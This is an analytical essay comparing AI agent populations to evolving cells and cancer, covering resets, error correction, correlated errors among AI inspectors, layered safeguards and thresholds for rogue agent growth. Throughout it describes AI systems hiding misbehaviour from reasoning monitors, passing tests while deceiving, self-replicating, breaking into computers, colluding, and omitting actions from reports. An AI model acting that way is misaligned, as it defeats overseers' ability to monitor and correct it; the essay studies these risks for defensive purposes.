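Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the idea of domestication assumes a central breeder, but anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A social media platform may favour versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't need a central breeder. Thousands of people with different tastes produced dog breeds, and an AI that a criminal has bred for attacks reflects the criminal's aims, not its own. He adds that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human without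 making them harder to control.

His chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to evade anyone. His dog example is better, but it also shows the limits of his argument. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. When people select for one trait, they can also spread an unwanted trait that comes with it. Developers who select for skill at long, difficult tasks might likewise get systems that persist when they should stop.

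### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry's short commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, called the warning about an approaching Darwinian danger overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that governments should act without waiting for proof when the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

They argue more specifically that breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour, or *phenotype*, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a test of 10,000 runs has a 99 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears in one run in a million. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that AI is opaque but points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still produced tame dogs. However, a badly bred dog can harm only a few people before its owner notices, so breeders could learn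 from their mistakes without risking catastrophe.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry replies that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks AI systems that seem to deceive are imitating the human behaviour in their training text.

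Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Selection can't act on perfect copies of a program until they start to differ. But if instances could copy themselves, the scheduler would no longer control their numbers, and that control is what keeps most instances from meeting the third condition. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects that some will eventually escape anyway. He thinks this would lead to a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

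Boudry has the stronger argument about ordinary chatbots in 2026. His remark about stakes is essentially the third condition, since selection cannot favour selfish behaviour where behaviour does not affect the number of copies. But behaviour lacks that effect only because of how operators run the models, and this changes once agents can start helpers that inherit their notes. A newly mutated skin cell has no interests in Boudry's sense either, yet if its mutation helps it multiply, selection among its descendants will favour further mutations that do the same.

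Domestication also does not rule out something like cancer. Selection among animals has favored cooperation between body cells for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than people have bred dogs, yet the cells still evolve in ways that harm the body within a single lifetime. A developer could release only the most obedient models and then let instances of one of them compete to leave successors. The PNAS debate is mostly about AI escaping human control, but a rogue lineage could arise inside a system that its operators still controlled as a whole.

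### Would selection by humans favour helpful AI?

In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model of control, an "aligned" instance spends some of its resources on helping humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on its own replication. Self-directed instances therefore multiply faster in normal times. But instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many at once, and humans may restore the ones that have been helpful.

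A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. In a normal period, a self-directed instance leaves three copies and an aligned one leaves two. In one period out of ten, a fault stops every instance, and humans restore only the aligned ones, which again leave two copies each. If a share *f* of the lineage is aligned in every period, its average long-run growth per period is

(3 − *f*)<sup>0.9</sup> × (2*f*)<sup>0.1</sup>.

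| Share aligned | Average growth per period |
|---|---|
| None | The lineage ends at the first fault |
| 10% | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times (the maximum) |
| 100% | 2 times |

Selection among lineages would thus favour one that is helpful 30 per cent of the time. That share would be zero if humans could not tell the two kinds apart and restored both equally, or if the instances could restore themselves without human help.

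The model gives some support to both sides of the PNAS debate. Human control over copying can favour helpful instances, as Boudry expects, but only while people can identify those instances and the instances still depend on people. Lo and Zhao also find that when people judge imperfectly, harsh penalties can favour systems that merely look compliant. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

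### Change without selection

Cells mutate by accident, but an AI instance can change its behaviour for a reason. It can read a document, find that its method is failing, and try a different method.

AI could evolve much faster than cells because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes, AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria picking up ready-made resistance genes from other lineages. A language model could work out what it needs in order to spread and then look for suitable code on the internet.

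Boudry argues that dangerous drives would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, unless someone programmed them in. That may be right for blind change, but it hardly applies to an instance that can plan. The multistage model has the same limitation. A bowel cell is very unlikely to collect six particular changes because each is a separate accident, but an agent with a reason to evade six safeguards may look for a way past all of them in one afternoon.

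Reasoning can also change a whole population without selection. Suppose 1,000 identical instances read the same misleading document, and each concludes that a rule no longer applies. The share that breaks the rule goes from zero to 100 per cent in a single step, although no instance has left more successors than any other. Fast copiers with a 10 per cent advantage would need 96 generations to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. The nearest equivalent in a body is a hormone, which can change the behaviour of millions of cells at once, but evolution has already shaped their response.

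OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately in security tests found ways to communicate, adopted goals from one another and broke into computer systems at OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. A behaviour can spread widely without any agent reproducing if agents take it up after reading a message or because they all reason alike. Coordinated misbehaviour by many agents is therefore not itself evidence of selection among lineages.

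Investigators could distinguish these explanations by tracing where each agent came from and what it inherited. They could also start fresh instances from the original file and give them the same task and messages. If these misbehave too, the behaviour does not depend on anything a particular lineage passed down, and deleting the first agents to misbehave would not help because their replacements would act the same way.

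## Can designers protect an AI population better than evolution protected bodies?

An operator who suspects a lineage of misbehaving can *reset* its instances, which means ending each one and replacing it with a fresh copy of a fixed saved state. The operator can also do this every day as a precaution. A reset removes everything an instance has acquired, useful or harmful. No animal can do this to its cells. If the saved state is sound and resets are frequent, a lineage has little time to change and no way to pass its changes on, so an AI population might never develop anything like cancer.

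### Short lives and identical copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, worked out such a scheme for emulations, which are software models of individual human brains that could do a person's work. Before using an emulation, its owner would save its state and make copies for testers to examine. The testers would give these copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations and inspect their software until they clearly understood the emulation's loyalties. Every working copy would then start from the same saved state, with the same motives. A fresh copy would replace it after a short time, so its values would have little chance to drift. Shulman thinks one saved state could supply billions of copies, enough to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with identical aims.

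Emulated people might object to this treatment, so Shulman's superorganisms depend on members that accept deletion. Operators of current AI systems have an easier task, because an instance usually ends when its work is finished.

The scheme needs a saved state that stays the same for as long as anyone uses it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider this part close to solved. They ask whether institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could pursue a fixed goal for millions or trillions of years. The goal could be complicated, because an institution could store an entire artificial mind that understands the goal and consult that mind about new cases.

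Their main tool for preserving the goal is digital error correction. In the simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of each bit (a one or zero in a file) and regularly sets them all to the majority value. An error survives only if most copies of the same bit flip between two checks. The table applies this to a model file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. It assumes that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, that errors are independent, and that the computer corrects them daily.

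| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits after a million years | Wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 billion | 4 trillion (half the file) |
| 3 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 5 | Almost certainly none (1 in 10 billion chance of any) | Almost certainly none (1 in 10 million chance of any) |

More efficient codes need less extra storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by performing each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues note that the extra computation is manageable even for enormous calculations, because the total number of steps needed to protect a calculation of *w* steps grows only in proportion to *w* log(*w*).

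At the error rate in the example, uncorrected computer memory is hardly more reliable than a cell. A human bowel stem cell gains about 47 mutations a year in a genome of some 6 billion letters, so each letter has about a 2 in 100 billion chance of changing on any day. Computers can do better because they can check each new copy of a file against a short "fingerprint" calculated from the original. If the fingerprint is 256 bits long, a randomly damaged copy has about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of passing. A cell's repair enzymes can compare the two strands of its DNA, but once both strands carry the same error, the cell cannot check its DNA against a neighbour that still has the original sequence. Checked copies of a file are therefore practically always identical, whereas a stem cell's daughters usually differ from the parent cell.

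Error correction cannot help if a fire destroys all the copies at once, so an institution would also have to store them in different places. It would have to keep replacing worn-out machines too. If each of five sites independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its copy on any day, and staff replace a lost copy within a day, the chance of losing all five on the same day within a billion years is about 1 in 2,700.

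Finnveden and colleagues apply the same reasoning to self-spreading faults. Diseases evolve because errors in copying DNA or RNA create new variants, but error correction could make such errors extremely rare when AI systems are copied. The systems would still vary somewhat because they have different experiences, but Finnveden and colleagues expect resets to limit this variation and supervisors to notice any fault that seemed to be copying itself.

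They call the argument about preserving information solid and are somewhat less sure that AI systems would remain faithful to the preserved goal. Overall, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, if it met no aliens. They are assessing feasibility, without predicting that anyone will build such an institution or arguing that anyone should.

### What a daily reset prevents

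Tissues also replace their cells, but they make the new ones from stem cells, so a new skin cell inherits every mutation its stem cell has collected since before birth. A reset is more like growing the cell again from the fertilised egg. In the closest medical equivalent, doctors freeze some of a patient's blood stem cells before intensive chemotherapy and return them afterwards, but those cells already carry decades of mutations.

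A small example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that an AI instance goes rogue only after three lasting changes, in any order. It might come to treat a rule as optional, start requesting more helpers than it needs, and leave these requests out of its reports. Let each change have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any day, independently of the others. If an instance keeps its memory for *L* days, the chance that it has all three changes by the end is

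(1 − 0.999<sup>*L*</sup>)<sup>3</sup>.

In a year, 365/*L* instances in succession fill the same job. The table compares different times between resets.

| Time between resets | Chance that a job produces a rogue instance in a year | Expected number in 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.004 |
| 7 days | 1 in 56,000 | 0.2 |
| 30 days | 1 in 3,200 | 3 |
| 365 days | 1 in 35 | 286 |

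An instance that keeps its memory for a year is about 78,000 times as likely to go rogue as a series of instances that the operator resets daily. Accidental changes are just as common in the daily instances, but the resets erase each change before the next is likely to occur, so the multistage process almost never gets past its first stage.

If one change were enough to make an instance go rogue, resets would not reduce the number of failures. About 31 per cent of jobs would produce a rogue instance during the year on any of these schedules. A daily reset would still end each rogue instance within a day, but this helps only if the instance cannot do serious harm or copy itself before then.

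A reset also has to cover everything an instance could pass on, including notes in a shared memory. Even then, the replacement may go wrong in the same way if it reads the same misleading document. An agent that can plan could also get past several safeguards deliberately, whereas a cell lineage depends on chance mutations to do so.

### The file stays the same, but behaviour may not

Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that a perfect file guarantees constant behaviour. An AI system has to learn about the world to do useful work, and learning could change its goals. This would not matter if designers could keep the goals in a separate component that learning did not affect. But human values seem to consist of many intuitions, habits and patterns of thought, all of which experience can change. If AGI is similar, nobody can be confident that its goals will never shift. Present language models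 are little reassurance, because they have no separate file of goals and the text they are given strongly affects what they do.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. An institution could frequently reset systems whose tasks need little background knowledge. AI researchers on a long project would need more time between resets, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea or design. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies from the original state, inform them in different ways and let them discuss the answer. If some line of thought still caused trouble, the institution could forbid it.

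That last precaution could be very expensive. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could stagnate completely. An AI company that must improve its products every few months cannot. Their argument therefore supports the claim that an institution *could* prevent drift much more strongly than the claim that a competitive one would.

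Testing has limits too. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system could behave well except when it meets an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody can factorise. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, warns that an AI might recognise a test and behave well until its release, much as Volkswagen's cars produced low emissions only during official tests. Discarding the candidates that fail can make this worse, because it favours any that are merely good at passing tests, as drug treatment favours resistant cells.

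Daily resets to one fixed state do not have this effect, because the replacements come from the saved file rather than from the survivors. The danger arises when developers choose the next saved state. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the system they examine could notice any clue that gave a test away. They add that testers may be able to read an AI system's internal computations, which would make deception harder. The first reply is weaker if each new system is more capable than its testers, and the second depends on progress in understanding how AI models work.

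### Experience is worth keeping

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson objected to Shulman's scheme because short-lived copies learn little. He points out that copies that do different jobs adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to combine everything they have learned in one mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. An operator that frequently resets its copies to one state could therefore lose out to a less careful competitor.

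Operators will therefore want to exempt some instances from resets, and the ones they most want to exempt are also the riskiest. An agent that has managed a large project for months knows a lot that would be hard to relearn, and it probably also has access to important systems. Suppose that, in the example above, the operator resets 9,900 instances daily and lets the other 100 keep their memories for a year. Those 100 would produce about three rogue instances a year, roughly 800 times as many as the other 9,900 combined.

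As a compromise, Shulman suggests saving a new snapshot after an emulation has learned what a job requires and making short-lived copies from that. This keeps the experience, but it makes the snapshot resemble a stem cell, because any harmful change the emulation acquired while learning passes to every copy. If each month's snapshot builds on the last, a lineage can keep collecting changes for a year or longer even though its working copies are short-lived, and only the tests between snapshots can prevent this.

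Finnveden and colleagues describe a safer but slower method. For each new skill, the institution would experiment to find the smallest change that gives the skill to an already trusted system, and then test the result thoroughly. The trusted system would stay the same, so changes would not pile up from one skill to the next. The method depends on skills being separable, which Hanson doubts.

Shulman also proposes something close to deliberate evolution. An owner could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. This programme would meet all three conditions for natural selection, the process that resets are supposed to prevent. Shulman warns that under intense competition, groups of emulations might have to adopt changes that made them more productive but also more likely to go insane or lose their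 original values.

### A flaw in every copy

Resetting an instance is useful only if the saved state is worth going back to. If training has left a hidden flaw in the weights, every instance starts with that flaw, and each reset restores it. Error correction would preserve the flaw along with the rest of the file.

A tumour begins in one cell among trillions of healthier ones, so a flaw shared by every copy of an AI model is closer to an inherited disorder such as Li-Fraumeni syndrome, in which every cell has only one working copy of TP53. Most people with the syndrome are healthy for years because each cell must acquire further changes before it becomes cancerous. A shared flaw in an AI model can do more harm because it might need only a trigger. If every instance behaves well until a certain kind of request or event occurs, all of them could misbehave together, and there would be no distinct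 rogue lineage to find or healthy majority to stop them.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or affects many instances at once. Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes among AI systems to remedy drift that is effectively random, but a vote cannot correct a flaw that all the systems share.

A uniform AI population has the great advantage that developers can repair all of it at once. A doctor cannot replace a faulty gene in every cell of an adult with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, but a developer who finds a flaw in one instance can fix the saved file and restart the others from it. Testers can also concentrate all their effort on that one file. But someone has to notice the flaw in time, and in a large AI system that will often be another AI.

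### Inspectors with the same blind spots

An inspector copied from the model that it inspects may miss the faults they have in common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to calculate the effect. Suppose that two inspectors wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

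*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

The table applies the formula to two equally good inspectors. The middle values of *ρ* are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one of their methods, for pairs of models from different families and pairs from the same family.

| Correlation between errors | Both miss it, if each misses 10% | Both miss it, if each misses 5% |
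|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% | 5% |

Choosing an inspector from another model family helps a little, but choosing a more accurate one can help more. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests of 15 models. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

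Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong answers. Errors coincided more among more accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

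A larger panel of inspectors does not necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. In the main test *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth less than three.

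Correlations between pairs of models can make a large panel of them look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems, but it suggests that some faults could get past every available model.

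How inspectors combine their opinions also matters, because a majority vote can overrule the one inspector who has noticed a problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. Finnveden and colleagues would let a few worried testers trigger a reset of both the suspect system and the other testers. This avoids the weakness of majority voting but causes more false alarms.

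Some evidence suggests that mixed inspection works better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer, not a different one. The study was small, and some of its original records were incomplete.

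Clearing an inspector's memory may not be enough. Song found that a model reviewing work in a fresh session scored only slightly better than one reviewing it in the conversation that produced it, and the difference could be due to chance. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that more capable models were more likely to recognise their own answers and tended to prefer them even when another answer was objectively better.

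The immune system also has to build its inspectors from the same genome as the cells they inspect. As each T cell develops, it cuts and rejoins its receptor genes at random, so one genome produces millions of different receptors. AI designers have no equally good method yet. Kohli varied the instructions and the randomness of the models' answers, but the panel was still worth little more than two judges.

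These experiments used exam questions, short claims and planted errors, so they provide little direct evidence of how well AI systems would detect a rogue agent. A fresh inspector might do fairly well at detecting an instance that had drifted on its own, because the inspector would not have the same changes. The correlations are more worrying for flaws in the saved state, because the inspector would have those flaws too.

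### Contracts or a league of AIs

Hanson doubts that anyone should try to build such a unified population. He observes that successful organisms and organisations often enforce strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values may take a lot of resources. Even perfectly shared values would not guarantee good coordination. Minds designed for extreme loyalty might also think less flexibly.

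Hanson would instead rely on property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its upkeep. The rules would still have to prevent theft, but the copies would not need to share one goal. Hanson admits that copies with the same training would find it easier to agree, but he expects this to produce somewhat larger teams rather than a single global superorganism.

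Hanson is persuasive on the drawbacks of uniformity, but his alternative would encourage evolution among the copies. If copies that earn more can stay alive longer or pay for more copies of themselves, their behaviour affects how many successors they have. Lineages that found profitable ways around the rules would then spread unless enforcement kept up. This may be tolerable in an economy, where competition is expected, but it would be a poor way to protect a population meant to serve one goal.

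Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which cooperating AIs, with human help, would band together against any AI that tried to exploit the others or seize control. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used "Leviathan" for a state to which people give up some of their power in exchange for protection. Hendrycks bases the idea partly on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how groups of humans unite against would-be tyrants. The AIs in the group could have different goals, as long as they had reliable ways to cooperate.

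Hendrycks sees several weaknesses in his own proposal:

- **Concentrated power.** The alliance works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined, and power often ends up in a few hands.
- **Collusion.** AIs that can cooperate against a defector can also cooperate against humans, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic.
- **Systemic failure.** The alliance reduces the danger from any one AI but creates a new danger that the whole system will fail.
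- **Weak ties to humans.** To discourage collusion, designers could make the AIs depend on people. But AIs that worked without people would be more efficient, so evolution would favour those that escaped this dependence.

He still thinks a group of AIs with differing goals would probably be less dangerous than one powerful AI. The measurements of shared errors weaken that argument, because AIs with different assigned goals may still have similar training and blind spots. Such AIs could all miss the same defector, or defect together.

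Shulman's plan for enforcing treaties between rival superorganisms tries to prevent this. Each inspection team would include copies from every side, and any member could alert the outside world on its own. The members could exchange only short, public messages, and the sides would regularly reset the whole team to saved states. Rivals have good reason to report one another's violations, whereas inspectors from a single lineage might all excuse the same violation.

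A unified AI system could apply the same method by using unrelated models as inspectors, although models from different companies share some errors, which would limit the benefit. The system would also lose some of its uniformity. Each added lineage would bring its own saved state, which might have its own hidden flaws and would also need testing.

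## Does the danger grow with the number of copies and with time?

Each extra instance and each extra day of running gives a rogue lineage another chance to start. Cancer likewise has more chances to start in large, long-lived animals, yet they get only a little more of it than small ones, because modest improvements in a cell's defences can offset an enormous number of cells. Modest improvements in an AI system's safeguards could similarly offset a large number of instances, provided that the safeguards do not all fail together.

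### One more safeguard can offset a thousandfold growth

Suppose an operator resets *N* instances at regular intervals, and that an instance can start a rogue lineage only by getting past *k* safeguards between two resets. The safeguards might be a filter on the notes it leaves for others, a limit on the helpers it can start, and an inspector that reviews its work. If each one fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the expected number of escapes per interval is

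*N* × *q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

An escape means one instance has got past every safeguard. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured these failure rates for a real system. With a million instances and three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000, the formula gives 0.001 escapes per interval, or one per thousand intervals.

| Instances | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|
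| 1,000 | One escape per million intervals | One per billion |
| 1 million | One per thousand | One per million |
| 1 billion | One per interval | One per thousand |

If each safeguard fails one time in 1,000, adding a fourth exactly offsets a thousandfold growth in the population. Making each of the three existing safeguards ten times more reliable would do the same. A whale could offset the cancer risk from its many cells either way. In colon cancer, however, each extra change the cancer needs makes it only about 41 times rarer, not 1,000 times.

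Resets also weaken the effect of time. In Calabrese and Shibata's equation, doubling a person's age multiplies the risk of colon cancer about 60-fold, because cells keep the changes they accumulate. If resets erase every partial failure, doubling the running time only doubles the expected number of escapes. One more safeguard can therefore offset a run a thousand times as long, while offsetting the same increase in an animal's lifespan would be much harder.

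The risk of an escape still grows with time. With daily resets and three safeguards, a population of a million has a 31 per cent chance of at least one escape in its first year and a 97 per cent chance within ten years. A fourth safeguard cuts the ten-year figure to 0.4 per cent.

### When one flaw defeats several safeguards

These low figures depend on the safeguards failing independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

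A much weaker connection can do most of the same damage. Suppose that, once the first safeguard has failed, a shared flaw defeats all the others in 1 case in 10,000. If *c* is the probability of this, the expected number of escapes per interval is

*N* × *q* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>*k* − 1</sup>].

The table uses a million instances and the same failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Safeguards | Escapes per 1,000 intervals, if independent | Escapes per 1,000 intervals, with the shared flaw |
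|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 100 |

With three safeguards, the flaw makes escapes about a hundred times as common. A fourth safeguard with the same flaw prevents only about 1 per cent of them, whereas one without it would prevent 90 per cent even if it failed one time in ten. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour safety techniques that fail in different circumstances from the rest over more reliable ones that fail in the same circumstances.

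Software gives a real example of how much shared flaws matter. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Taking a majority vote within every possible group of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. That is a worthwhile gain, but groups of independent versions would have averaged less than one failure.

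The average of 131 combines two very different results. Voting removed every failure in 11,844 of the 17,296 groups, so the others averaged about 416, slightly worse than a single version, presumably because two of their three versions had the same bug. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

AI safeguards may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. The three cheapest techniques, which all train a model on feedback from people or other models, were vulnerable to nearly all the same conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model learned dangerous behaviour from its safety training. These are exploratory judgements, not measurements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of the same problem when AI writes, protects and tests a piece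 of software.

You also can't tell from an average whether instances escape one at a time or together. A rate of 0.1 escapes per interval could mean that one instance escapes every ten intervals on average, or that a single event triggers the flaw in all million instances once every ten million intervals on average. An operator might easily handle occasional single escapes but have no chance of containing all million at once.

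### Most escapes need not lead to a takeover

An escaped instance threatens the system only if its lineage grows. Let *R* be the average number of copies that a rogue instance makes before the operator removes it. If *R* is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the lineage dies out. Counting the original instance, an escape then leads to an average of

1 / (1 − *R*)

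rogue instances in total. That is two if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99.

New escapes can keep some rogue instances present even though every lineage dies out. If there are 0.1 escapes per day, *R* is 0.9 and each rogue instance lasts a day, then on average one rogue instance will be present at any time. An operator who kept finding rogue instances might think that a single lineage had become established, when many short-lived ones had come and gone. Tracing the instances' ancestry would show which had happened.

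Short-lived lineages are still dangerous if they can change. Epidemiologists study this problem in viruses that pass from animals to people. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* models a poorly adapted pathogen that repeatedly enters the human population and usually dies out, until one introduction adapts well enough to spread. *Influenza emergence in the face of evolutionary constraints* examines whether a strain with *R* below 1 can mutate before it disappears.

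For example, suppose that each rogue instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acquiring a change that raises *R* above 1. With 0.1 escapes per day, such a change would appear about once every 27 years if *R* started at 0.9, and about once every 137 years if it started at 0.5. Removing rogue instances faster therefore makes such a change less likely, even when *R* is already below 1.

A lineage with *R* above 1 can still die out by chance. In a standard epidemic model, a lineage that starts with one member does so with probability 1/*R*, which is about 91 per cent if *R* is 1.1 and 50 per cent if *R* is 2.

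### A threshold for agents that collaborate

*R* may itself depend on how many rogue agents there are, if they help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. Suppose first that they work alone. Let *s* be the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, *κ* the average number of agents that a success adds, and *μ* the share of agents that shut down or lose access during the time an attempt takes. The expected population grows only if

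*κs* > *μ*.

The number of agents makes no difference to this condition, because a population twice as large gains and loses twice as many.

If the agents collaborate, they make one joint attempt and can divide up the search for a way in. Its chance of success, *p*, then rises with the number of agents, *M*. If a group of *M*<sub>0</sub> agents has succeeded in a share *p*<sub>0</sub> of tests, Crawley and Tanaka's formula for a larger group is

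*p*(*M*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*M*/*M*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *β* measures how much a group gains from extra members. A success now adds *κ* agents for every existing one, so the population grows if *κp*(*M*) is greater than *μ*. This happens once *M* exceeds

*M*<sub>crit</sub> = *M*<sub>0</sub> × [(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *μ*/*κ*)]<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to replace its losses, and *β* is 0.035. The threshold is then about 463 agents. The table shows the expected growth when *κ* is 1 and *μ* is 0.2, values that fit the example.

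| Rogue agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected change in numbers per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong *Allee effect*, after Warder Clyde Allee, who helped show in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

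The threshold depends on several assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- The same share of agents drops out during each attempt, however many there are.
- The agents do not run short of computers or stolen passwords.
- A successful attempt adds more agents than the population loses in the same time.
- The useful work that a group does is proportional to its size.

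Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about useful work. If work grows more slowly than the population, the threshold in their example can rise to about 1,700. If a bottleneck limits the total work, the threshold is about 550, but no population can grow when *β* is below about 0.026. If members of large groups hinder one another, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow.

The constant loss rate is harder to accept, because a large group of intruders is probably easier to notice than a small one. If defenders could remove 30 per cent instead of 20 per cent of a group of 10,000 during each attempt, that group would shrink too. But a large group might be better at disabling the defences.

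The value of *β* is also very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents that tried to exploit known software flaws. The fitted values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold could be from about 90 to 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three points, and the tests did not involve starting new agents. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, measure how their abilities grow, and repeat the process for each new model.

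The model doesn't require the agents to form a lineage, because a population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running. But if a threshold exists, shared flaws become more dangerous. In the example, a defender could remove many agents that escaped one at a time, but if one flaw released 1,000 agents at once, the group would already be large enough to grow.

### What a population of one cannot learn from

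Animals' defences against cancer improved because many animals died of it while others survived and bred. A singleton cannot gain defences this way, because it has no rivals whose failures it could learn from and a single fatal failure ends it.

A comment on an internet forum argues against relying on a singleton to protect human values. The commenter observes that animals have survived hundreds of millions of years of cancer because when one dies, others still carry much the same genes. A single giant organism could be far better than any animal at suppressing cancer, but one fatal case would still leave no others to carry its genes.

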